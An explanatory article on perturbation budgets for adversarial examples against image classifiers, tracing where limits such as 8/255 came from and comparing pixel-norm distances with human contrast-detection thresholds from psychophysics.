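# Lp-norm perturbation budgets and human visual detection thresholds

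## Background on pixel norms, contrast and detection thresholds

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that a computer model misclassifies it. The change is usually small, so a person might still see a panda in a photograph that the model labels a gibbon. Most researchers who study these images limit the size of the change with a single number, called the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

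Papers in the field often call every change within the budget imperceptible. This is a claim about human vision, whose limits scientists have measured since the nineteenth century. Attack papers measure changes in steps on the pixel scale, while vision papers report a pattern's contrast, its fineness as seen from the observer's position, and how often observers detected it. Comparing the two requires some terms from each field and a formula for converting pixel values to contrast.

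### An image as a list of numbers

A digital colour image stores three numbers for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a grey level, even in a colour channel. An image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a list of 3hw values. Each 32-by-32 picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 3,072 values. A 224-by-224 photograph, a common input size for models that classify the larger ImageNet pictures, has 150,528.

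Most models take pixel values divided by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why a change of eight grey levels is written as 8/255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report all their distances on this scale, so turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1. Some papers keep the original scale, and their numbers are 255 times larger for the same change.

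Subtract the original from the altered image, value by value, and the result is the perturbation, written δ: another list of n numbers, most of them small. A norm reduces this list to one number. The general formula for the Lp-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and attack papers mostly use three members of the family:

- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|). The formula approaches this as p grows.
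- L0 is the number of values that changed at all, whatever the amount. It is a norm by courtesy, since it does not come from the formula.

Papers count L0 differently. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel adds one to the total if any of its three colour values differs, while others count each colour value separately.

Converting between the norms is easy when every changed value moves by the same amount. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) uses the rule that if s values each move by a, up or down, the Lp-norm is a·s^(1/p). The L2 norm is then a√s, and the L-infinity norm is just a. The table applies this rule, with L2 on the 0 to 1 scale.

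| Image | Change | Values changed | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32×3 | 8 levels in every value | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| 32×32×3 | 1 level in every value | 3,072 | 1/255 | 0.22 |
| 32×32×3 | about 2.3 levels in every value | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 0.50 |
| 32×32×3 | about 128 levels in one channel of one pixel | 1 | 128/255 | 0.50 |
| 224×224×3 | 8 levels in every value | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |
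| 224×224×3 | 1 level in every value | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| 224×224×3 | 1 level in about 11% of the values | about 16,300 | 1/255 | 0.50 |

An L2 budget means little without the image size, because the L2 norm of a uniform change grows with the square root of the number of values, n. Changing every value by eight levels gives an L2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224-by-224 photograph. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of 2.3 levels across the whole CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly over the photograph, it allows only a third of a level, which an 8-bit file cannot store. Dividing L2 by √n gives the root-mean-square change, which does not depend on image size, but budgets are rarely stated that way.

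The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any value, not how many values change. Changing one value in a 32×32 RGB image by 8/255 therefore uses the same budget as changing all 3,072 by that amount, though the second change is 55 times as large in L2. An L2 distance of 0.5 can likewise describe either a faint shift of every value or a change to a single red, green or blue value by half its range.

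### The attack as an optimisation problem

With a norm in hand, one can say exactly what an attacker is looking for. Write x₀ for the original image, y for its correct label, θ for the model's internal settings and ℓ for the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, give the usual formulation:

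maximise ℓ(x, y, θ) over all images x, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance, nearly always one of the norms above, and ε (epsilon) is the budget. The problem covers every perturbation within the budget and no others.

The other common version is to find the smallest d(x, x₀) that still produces a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's attacks use a stricter form of this, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. This version gives a distance for each image, and nobody has to choose ε beforehand. Benchmarks mostly use the fixed-budget version because it gives a yes or no for each image, although someone must then decide what ε should be. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

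The fast gradient sign method, an early attack for L-infinity, shows how an attacker uses up a budget. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each of the n values the direction, up or down, that raises the loss. Then every value moves by the full ε in its own bad direction:

x = x₀ + ε · sign(∇ℓ)

Projected gradient descent is the stronger, iterated version of the one-step attack. It takes many small steps of the same kind, and whenever a step leaves the permitted region, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Under an L-infinity limit, the one-step attack changes almost every value by exactly ε. The exceptions are values that would go past black or white and values with a gradient of zero. The "8 levels in every value" rows of the table are therefore close to what the one-step attack produces with a budget of 8/255.

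In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the same maximisation inside a minimisation, in which the trainer looks for model settings θ that keep the loss low under the worst attack the permitted set allows. They intend the set to capture perceptual similarity between images, and use the L-infinity ball while calling for more comprehensive notions of similarity. Carlini and Wagner likewise grant that no distance metric matches human similarity perfectly. The mathematics works for any permitted set, so it does not guarantee that people cannot see the changes the set allows.

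### What a detection threshold is

The probability that a person detects a pattern rises smoothly with the pattern's contrast. There is no fixed contrast below which the pattern is invisible and above which it is plain. Someone shown the same very faint pattern fifty times will see it on some trials and miss it on others, because attention drifts and the nervous system is noisy.

The curve that relates strength to performance is the psychometric function. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, write it as

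ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

where x is the strength of the stimulus, say its contrast, and F is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The other two terms deal with behaviour that has little to do with seeing. Gamma (γ) is the score when there is nothing to see, and lambda (λ) is the rate of lapses, trials on which the observer blinks or presses the wrong key however strong the stimulus.

The value of γ depends on the task. In a forced-choice task, the observer sees two or more pictures and must pick the one that contains the signal. With m pictures, a blind guess is right 1/m of the time, so with two pictures the curve starts at 50%. In a yes/no task, the observer sees one picture and answers whether it contains the signal. Here γ is the false alarm rate, the share of blank trials on which the observer answers "yes".

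The threshold is the strength at which the curve reaches a level set by convention, usually halfway between its bottom and top. In a two-picture forced-choice task, that level is about 75% correct. A threshold quoted without its task and level is hard to use.

Detection improves gradually around the threshold. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, fit a common S-shaped curve, the Weibull function F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β), to example data from a two-picture task and get α = 1.573 and β = 4.36. The halfway point between guessing and perfect performance, 75% correct, falls at a strength of about 1.45. At 80% of that strength the curve still predicts about 62% correct answers, clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, and at 120% it predicts about 89%. People therefore detect a change somewhat below threshold less often, but over many images or many looks they will sometimes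 detect it.

Their example also shows how much a single trial can affect such measurements. The imagined observer does six blocks of 50 trials, but blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong. If the fit assumes that observers never lapse, this trial nearly halves the estimated slope of the curve, from 1.045 to 0.560. Letting λ take a small positive value brings the estimate back up to 1.062.

### False alarms and d-prime

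Another difficulty with yes/no tasks, such as asking people whether an image looks altered, is that some people say "yes" at the slightest suspicion and others only when they are sure. Two observers with equally good eyes can therefore have very different detection rates.

Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to detect a signal from their willingness to report one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the standard account in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each trial produces a level of internal evidence that varies from trial to trial but is higher on average when a signal is present. The observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds their own cut-off, called the criterion. A "yes" is a hit if a signal was present and a false alarm if the trial was blank. Lowering the criterion raises the rates of both. Getting more hits with fewer false alarms requires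 higher sensitivity, which means less overlap between the distributions of evidence on signal and blank trials.

In their illustration, the evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 2 on signal trials, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With the criterion at 0.5, the observer scores 93% hits and 31% false alarms. With the criterion at 1.5, the same observer, looking at the same pictures, scores 69% hits and 7% false alarms. Someone who reported only the hits would wrongly conclude that the pictures had become harder to tell apart.

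The measure d-prime (d′) recovers the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Take 80% hits and 20% false alarms. The z-score of 0.80 is 0.84 and that of 0.20 is −0.84, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell signal from blank at all. The hit rate alone settles very little: for the same 80% hits, the table in MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a reference page from a Cambridge brain-science unit, gives 2.49 when false alarms are at 5% and only 1.09 when they are at 40%.

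The formula assumes that both distributions of evidence are normal and equally wide. If either assumption fails, d′ shifts with the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov find the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and a plain yes/no experiment cannot test it. Small experiments can also produce perfect scores, which make d′ infinite. One usual correction is to add half a response to each count and one trial to each total. For an observer with 20 hits out of 20 and no false alarms, this gives a d′ of about 4.

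Forced choice avoids most of this problem because the observer compares pictures with each other and needs no criterion. Results can also be converted between the two kinds of task. If the assumptions hold, an observer with a given d′ should get a proportion Φ(d′/√2) right in two-picture forced choice, where Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 1.7 gives about 88% correct, and the usual threshold of 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. In a yes/no task, a cautious observer who allows only 5% false alarms should report a change at that threshold about 24% of the time. A finding that "most people did not notice" is therefore compatible with a change that people can see.

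Work on images often uses a related term, the just noticeable difference (JND), which is the smallest change from a given image, in a given direction, that an observer notices. The direction is a fixed pattern v. The experimenter adds a times v to the starting image x₀ and increases a until the observer sees a difference. The JND depends on both the image and the pattern, so a photograph has a separate JND for each pattern one might add to it. Sen and colleagues measured JNDs by having participants turn up the change with arrow keys and submit the image when it first looked different. This method is quick, but it lets each participant choose how sure to be before submitting. Participants could also return to the original at any time, which Sen and colleagues note a human inspector in a real application may not be able to do.

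### From pixel values to contrast

Vision scientists seldom express a threshold in grey levels, since a grey level is an instruction to a screen and what reaches the eye is light. The quantity they use most is contrast. For a pattern that swings evenly above and below an average luminance (luminance is the physical measure closest to brightness), contrast is the difference between the peak and the average, divided by the average. In terms of the lightest and darkest parts it is

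C = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

Counting the full swing from darkest to lightest instead would double every figure below.

The light a screen emits rises nonlinearly with pixel value. *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996) proposed sRGB, which has since been standardised and is now the default for images on the web. Its curve closely follows a power law with exponent 2.2, so a pixel of value v has luminance roughly proportional to v^2.2. A mid-grey pixel at 128 emits about 22% as much light as a white one.

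A power law makes the conversion short. If L is proportional to v^2.2, a small change in v produces a proportional change in L that is 2.2 times as large: dL/L = 2.2 · dv/v. A pattern that moves d levels up and d levels down around a value v therefore has contrast

C ≈ 2.2 × d / v

A perturbation of eight levels around mid-grey gives a contrast of 2.2 × 8 / 128, or about 14%. The exact power law gives 13.7%, so the approximation introduces almost no error here. One level gives a contrast of about 1.7%.

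Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, and they call such changes impossible to detect visually. At mid-grey, these changes form patterns of at most 1.7% contrast, so we can check the claim against measured detection thresholds.

By the same formula, a given number of grey levels produces more contrast in dark regions than in light ones. Eight levels around a dark value of 40 give 44% contrast, while eight around a light value of 200 give about 9%. The figure for dark regions is an upper estimate, because room light reflecting off the screen reduces contrast there. Real screens also depart from the 2.2 law in other ways. The monitors that Stokes and colleagues describe had an average exponent of 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With an exponent of 2.0 or 2.4, eight levels around mid-grey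 would give 12.5% or 15% contrast, respectively.

The formula applies only if the change is symmetric and the three colour channels change together. If half the pixels rise by eight levels and the rest stay the same, the contrast is only about 7%. If every pixel rises by eight, the picture becomes 14% brighter but contains no pattern. Green contributes about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%, so an eight-level pattern in blue alone on a mid-grey area has a luminance contrast of about 1%. The pattern also changes the area's colour, which luminance contrast does not measure.

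Vision scientists describe how fine a pattern is by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit into one degree of the visual field. Contrast does not measure this. A degree is about the width of one centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away. On a screen with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, that centimetre holds 40 pixels. The finest pattern the screen can show has one light and one dark pixel per cycle, so its spatial frequency is 20 cycles per degree at that distance and 40 at twice the distance.

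Adding stripes of plus and minus eight levels to a uniform mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels on that screen produces a pattern of 20 cycles per degree if each stripe is one pixel wide, or 2.5 cycles per degree if each is eight pixels wide. Both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 8/255, an L2 norm of 12.2 and a nominal contrast of 14%, but the contrast a person needs to see stripes depends heavily on their frequency.

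## How 8/255 and the other standard budgets were chosen

Most of the budgets in use today go back to papers from 2014 to 2017. The researchers who introduced them did not measure when people notice a change. They gave other reasons, or none, and those reasons are of five kinds:

- Sensor precision: a camera or file format would lose a change this small, so a model should ignore it.
- Visibility: people cannot see the change, or can barely see it.
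- Label preservation: people can still tell what the picture shows.
- Difficulty: attacks within the budget fool current models often enough for the test to be informative.
- Comparability: earlier papers used the same number.

These reasons support budgets of very different sizes. For a black-and-white picture of a digit, a budget based on sensor precision allows a change of less than one grey level, while one based on preserving the label allows more than 60.

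### Visual inspection and the precision argument

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* but did not set a budget. They searched for the smallest L2 change that made a network assign a label they had chosen, and reported the sizes of these changes. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels, over 64 randomly chosen images.

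"Intriguing properties of neural networks" judged visibility by eye. Its AlexNet figure shows each original beside its altered version, with the difference between the two magnified ten times. The paper variously calls the changes "hardly perceptible", "imperceptible" and "visually hard to distinguish", which are different claims. The last description also covers its images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the average change needed to make a network fail on every image ranged from 15 to 36 grey levels, depending on the network.

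Szegedy and colleagues also argued that imperceptible changes do not normally alter an image's class. If so, an invisible change preserves the correct label, and any new answer from the model must be wrong.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and argued for an L-infinity limit based on the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If every value in a perturbation is smaller than that, a camera or file would record the original and perturbed images identically, and a classifier should give them the same label. The condition applies to each value separately, so it limits the largest single change, which is what the L-infinity norm measures.

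They then showed why a model might break this rule. A linear model multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the total. The total rises by εmn. The perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε however large the image is, but the change in the total grows with n. With ε at 1/255 and an average weight size of 0.01, the total rises by 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 5.9 for a 224-by-224 photograph.

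Read strictly, the precision argument covers only changes of less than one grey level, because an 8-bit file can record a change of a full level. The argument also has nothing to do with eyesight, since it would allow changes 17 times as large for a camera that stored only 16 shades of grey.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of .007 in their ImageNet demonstration, in which GoogLeNet labelled a panda a gibbon. They explain that .007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers, so the perturbation was one grey level. Multiplying .007 by 255 gives 1.8 grey levels instead, but that conversion works only for inputs that run from 0 to 1, and GoogLeNet's evidently did not. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, one grey level is 2/255, or about .008.

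### 0.25 and 0.3 on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images with an ε of .25. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so .25 is about 64 grey levels, far too large a change for the precision argument to apply.

Their reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, recording either ink or no ink. The perturbation can raise a blank pixel from 0 to at most .25 and lower a fully inked one from 1 to no less than .75, so a classifier could recover almost every pixel by thresholding at one half. They add that people read the altered digits without difficulty, though they describe no experiment. Both points concern whether the label is preserved. Patches 64 levels lighter than a black background are still easy to notice, even though the digit remains readable.

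Mądry and colleagues raised the MNIST budget to 0.3, about 77 grey levels, without giving a reason. The ink-or-no-ink argument holds for any budget below 0.5, including this one. It fails above 0.5 because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniform grey. They were criticising an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attacker.

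"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that its network classified 89.3% of MNIST digits correctly under the strongest attack tested at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Accuracy dropped sharply just past that budget, so a slightly larger one would have produced a much worse score.

### 8/255 on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of .1 on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The budget was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not the 25 grey levels that .1 would represent on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They explain the scale but don't say why they chose this ε.

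Mądry and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 budget at eight grey levels. They trained and tested their networks against changes of up to that size but gave no reason for the number. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. That aim might justify the set's shape, which they took from earlier work, but it does not explain why they chose eight levels rather than four or sixteen.

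The difficulty of defending against 8/255 perturbations may help explain why the budget lasted. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack at this budget. This left room for both defences and attacks to improve. Mądry and colleagues also published their code and invited other researchers to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which gave those who accepted a reason to use the same two budgets.

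Papers soon began to cite invisibility as the justification for budgets that had been set without a stated reason. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give 0.031, or 8/256, as their example of an L-infinity distance. They write that two images with a small distortion in L-infinity or L2 "will appear visually identical".

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measures robustness on CIFAR-10 over a range of budgets and proposes two upper limits for that range. The first is 16 grey levels, twice the 8/255 budget, on the grounds that people can see anything larger. The second is 30 grey levels, beyond which, it argues, people would no longer recognise the class. Few papers separate visibility from label preservation in this way when they set a budget. However, the paper supports both limits only with a figure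 of example images, and a reader with a different screen might choose different limits.

### 16/255 and 4/255 on ImageNet

The ImageNet budget of 16 is the most fully justified of the L-infinity limits. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets from 2 to 128 grey levels. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32 and fell almost to zero by 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognisable even to people. Attacks that took many small steps made finer changes, which fooled the network more often and left the picture intact.

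Kurakin and colleagues limited the rest of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer and gave two reasons. Changes of this size look like slight noise "if perceived at all", and attacks within the limit still cause plenty of errors. They worded the visibility claim carefully, allowing that people will sometimes see the noise. A pattern of plus and minus 16 levels around mid-grey has a contrast of about 27%. The second reason does not require a limit as high as 16, because changes of two levels already caused so many errors. They may have chosen a generous limit because in the experiments that followed, the changes had to survive being printed and photographed with a phone, though they do not say so.

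A contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference replaced this single limit with a range. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers divided ImageNet-like photographs into batches of 100 and drew a limit for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They gave this limit to every attack program, and their software reduced any larger change to that limit before passing the images to the defences. The contest needed a common rule for the 156 attacks and 107 defences in its final round, because without one an attacker could have replaced the photograph with a picture of something else.

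*CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper about attacks for the follow-up contest, gives the limit as a whole number from 4 to 16 and describes its purpose as ensuring that the distortions were "visually imperceptible". This is a stronger claim than "if perceived at all", the wording used two years earlier.

The budgets in the 2017 contest ranged from 4/255 to 16/255. Benchmarks for ImageNet defences later adopted 4/255 as their usual limit, while many attack papers kept to 16/255. This fourfold difference probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks. A small budget keeps the scores of defences well above zero, and a large one helps attacks that must work on models the attacker has never seen. Visibility cannot explain the difference, because both groups of researchers worked on the same photographs.

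### L2 and L0 budgets

Early work with L2 mostly needed no budget, because attacks such as those of Szegedy and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner minimised the distance. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used 200 classes of small ImageNet pictures, scored each defence by how far attackers had to move an image before the defence failed. It could therefore rank defences without setting a limit on the size of the change. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry, whose average L2 distance was 11% larger than the runner-up's.

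Fixed L2 limits, such as the 0.5 now usual for CIFAR-10, became standard in benchmarks later, and this early work gives no reason to choose 0.5 in particular. The value also does not follow from the L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 change more than three times as large on the same images.

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with L2 changes of up to 4.5 and remarked that changes this large could confuse even a person. An attacker can reach 4.5 by switching about 20 pixels from blank to full ink, enough to add a short stroke to a digit. Their L-infinity budget of 0.3 permits an L2 norm of up to 8.4, but only if the attacker changes every pixel by the full 0.3.

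Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) set the main early L0 budget in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Their saliency-map attack finds the pair of pixels that would most push the network towards a chosen wrong label, sets both to full intensity, and repeats. On MNIST, they stopped the attack once it had altered 14.5% of the pixels, because 97.1% of attacks succeeded within that cap and a higher one added little. They therefore based the cap on how hard the attack was. Most attacks needed far fewer changes, and successful ones altered 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

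They also tested 349 people recruited online, who looked at original or altered samples and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels altered. Beyond that level, accuracy fell to 71%. The attack changes two pixels at a time, so its 14.5% cap allows at most 112 altered pixels, or 14.29% of the image, which is the level beyond which accuracy fell.

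The results from Papernot and colleagues are good evidence that the perturbation preserves an image's label, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that humans cannot perceive the perturbation. Nobody asked the participants whether an image looked altered, and a person can read a 7 correctly while clearly seeing dots scattered over it.

In 2017, Su, Vargas and Sakurai used the smallest possible L0 budget in an attack that changes one pixel. This budget allows even a bright dot on a dark background.

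### The stated reasons compared

| Budget | Images | Source | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit; average L2-type change of 1.7 levels | ImageNet | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Hard to see in example images | Visibility |
| .007 on the network's input scale (1 level) | ImageNet | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Smallest bit of an 8-bit image | Sensor precision |
| .25 (64 levels) | MNIST | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Pixels are nearly binary, and people can read the digits | Label preservation |
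| .1 on preprocessed values | CIFAR-10 | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | None for the size | None |
| 14.5% of pixels (L0) | MNIST | Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | Attack success levels off, and people can name the digits | Difficulty, label preservation |
| 16 levels | ImageNet | Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | Slight noise if seen at all, and many errors | Visibility, difficulty |
| 0.3 (77 levels) | MNIST | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None for the size | None |
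| 8 levels | CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None for the size | None |
| 4 to 16 levels | ImageNet-like | NIPS contest, 2017 | Imperceptibility, in *CAAD 2018*'s account of the follow-up | Visibility, comparability |

The budget that became best known, eight levels on CIFAR-10, is among those that arrived without a reason.

### How later papers inherited the numbers

Researchers were copying one another's distance measures before the budgets became standard. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L-infinity because most existing work had used one of the three, and said they were not judging which was best. They also described the ε in the fast gradient sign method as small enough "to be undetectable". That description fits the one-level change Goodfellow and colleagues made to the panda image, but not the 64-level changes they made to digits.

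Papers on ImageNet then took 16/255 from the contest and from each other. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) calls it the "competition distortion bound" and doubles it to 32/255 for attacks that must produce one particular wrong label. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) tested a defence based on image compression at 16/255 because other leading ImageNet defences had used that strength. They did not claim that changes of this size were always invisible, and the change is easy to see in one of their examples, a photograph of mountains. Attacks on vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text, now commonly use 16/255 as well.

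Researchers have good reason to copy a budget from earlier work. If every group picked its own, nobody could tell whether a new defence was better than an old one or had only faced weaker attacks. Any shared budget solves this problem, even an arbitrary one. But wide use does not make a budget a better estimate of which changes people can see.

*QShield* (2026), which proposes a defence built on quantum circuits, still gives the old reasons for its budgets. It allows larger changes on MNIST because of the dataset's "binary nature" and smaller ones on CIFAR-10 to preserve visual fidelity. Its budgets are also meant to balance imperceptibility against the effectiveness of the attack. These aims conflict because a larger budget makes the attack more effective but the change easier to see.

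Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about taking their budget from earlier work. In *SORA*, a paper on training robust classifiers with little computation, they use 8/255 on five of their six datasets, "similar to all previous works". That phrase overstates the agreement, since many ImageNet papers have used 4/255 or 16/255. Their choice also applies the same limit to 28-by-28 pictures of bowel tissue, 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images and 224-by-224 photographs.

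Teymourian and colleagues lower the limit to 3/255 on the sixth dataset, TissueMNIST, which contains greyscale images of kidney cells, also 28 by 28 pixels. They do this to follow Szegedy and colleagues' convention that the changes be imperceptible, and to avoid accidentally changing an image's true label. So they did not think 8/255 was safe for every kind of image.

They do not explain why greyscale images need a limit less than half as large. This may be partly because a greyscale change always moves red, green and blue together, while an attack on a colour image can move them in different directions, so that their effects on luminance partly cancel. If the three channels moved independently, an eight-level change around mid-grey would affect luminance about as much as a six-level change in greyscale, which would justify a limit of 6/255. The rest of the reduction must have another reason,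 such as how the cell images look, and the same concern might apply to the bowel-tissue images, which kept the full 8/255.

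## Whether changes of equal norm are equally visible

A norm can serve as a limit on visibility only if people's ability to notice a change depends on that norm and on nothing else about the change. Sen and colleagues wrote this assumption out exactly so that they could test it. In their version, one value of p works for all images, and each image x₀ has its own threshold r(x₀), such that a typical observer

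- sees no difference between x and x₀ if ‖x − x₀‖ₚ < r(x₀), and
- notices a difference if ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≥ r(x₀).

The typical observer represents the median of the population. Using a budget of 8/255 in a benchmark requires a stronger assumption, because it applies the same threshold to every image in a dataset.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) separates the assumption into two claims. A small norm is sufficient if every altered image within the budget looks the same as the original, and necessary if every altered image that looks the same is within the budget. Most researchers had taken both for granted. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) describes the convention as treating an altered image as a valid adversarial example "if and only if" its norm is small enough.

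If a small norm does not guarantee that a change is invisible, the budget allows some visible changes, and a defender spends effort on attacks that a human inspector would catch. If a change can be invisible without having a small norm, the budget excludes some invisible changes. Sen and colleagues consider this second error the dangerous one, because the defender never prepares for such changes and the inspector never sees them.

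It is easy to set a norm budget that excludes every visible change, or one that includes every invisible change, but hard to find one that does both, even roughly. An L-infinity budget of less than one grey level excludes every visible change, because an 8-bit file cannot store any change that small. A budget of 255 levels includes every invisible change, because it includes every possible image.

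### Why rearranging a perturbation matters

The Lp norm is computed from a sum of powers of absolute values, so an attacker can move a perturbation's values to other pixels, or flip any of their signs, without changing the norm. This is also true of L-infinity and L0.

A uniform mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels can be perturbed by adding a smooth ramp that runs from minus eight levels at the left edge to plus eight at the right. The ramp has an L-infinity norm of 8/255 and an L2 norm of about 7.0. Randomly shuffling its values leaves every Lp-norm the same but turns a gentle change of shading into noise.

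To complete the proof, we need only the fact that people detect some perturbation and a rearranged version of it at different strengths. Suppose they notice the first from strength a and the second only from a greater strength b. At any strength between a and b, the two perturbations have equal norms but people see only the first, so no threshold on the norm can separate them, whatever the value of p. Giving each image its own threshold doesn't help, because both perturbations apply to the same image.

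Four perturbations of the mid-grey image show how much visibility can differ when the norm is equal. Each changes every value by exactly eight levels, so all four have the same norm for every p. The table again assumes a screen with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide.

| Change of eight levels in every value | Effect on the light | Cycles per degree at 57 cm | Cycles per degree at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
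| Uniform brightening | 14% brighter, no pattern | none | none |
| Stripes eight pixels wide | 14% contrast | 2.5 | 9 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 14% contrast | 28 | 99 |
| Random plus or minus eight at each pixel | 14% contrast, irregular | everything up to 28 | everything up to 99 |

From two metres, the stripes are still easy to see, but the checkerboard is too fine for the eye to resolve and looks flat grey. The finest part of the noise also disappears, though the coarser part may show as faint mottling. The brightening has no pattern at any distance, so someone who had never seen the original would have little reason to suspect it.

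Changes of equal norm can also differ in visibility in photographs. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, added 20 grey levels to every pixel of a picture, then made a second version in which the sign of each change was random. The first picture looks a little brighter, and the second is covered in grain. They also altered a portrait of Einstein in six ways, including a contrast stretch, blur, added noise and heavy compression, each with a root-mean-square change of about 17.5 levels. The results differ obviously in quality.

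Wang and Bovik also point out that the L2 norm stays the same when one rewrites a perturbation as a sum of waves of different frequencies. An attacker could therefore move all of a perturbation's energy from coarse waves to fine ones without changing its L2 norm. The other norms generally change under that operation, but they share the problems with order and sign.

### Small shifts and rotations

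Shifting a photograph by one pixel gives each pixel its neighbour's value. In smooth areas this changes little, but along a sharp edge between black and white it changes values by nearly the full range. Even this small shift can therefore have an L-infinity norm close to 1, and a large L2 norm if the picture has a lot of detail.

Sharif and colleagues measured the norms of the changes to two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly shifted and rotated. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each picture. The L2 norm was at least 15.83, about 32 times the usual budget of 0.5, and the L-infinity norm was at least 0.87, about 28 times the usual budget of 8/255. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) extends the comparison to the whole CIFAR-10 test set. No picture stayed within the norm budgets after scaling,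 rotation and shifting, although the altered pictures look very similar to the originals.

However, people may notice a change even when the altered picture looks similar to the original. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width, and filled the gaps with black. Anyone would notice the largest of these changes. A search through the allowed rotations and shifts cut a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 93% to 3%, which is good evidence that models fail on ordinary changes of viewpoint, but the experiments do not establish how much movement people miss.

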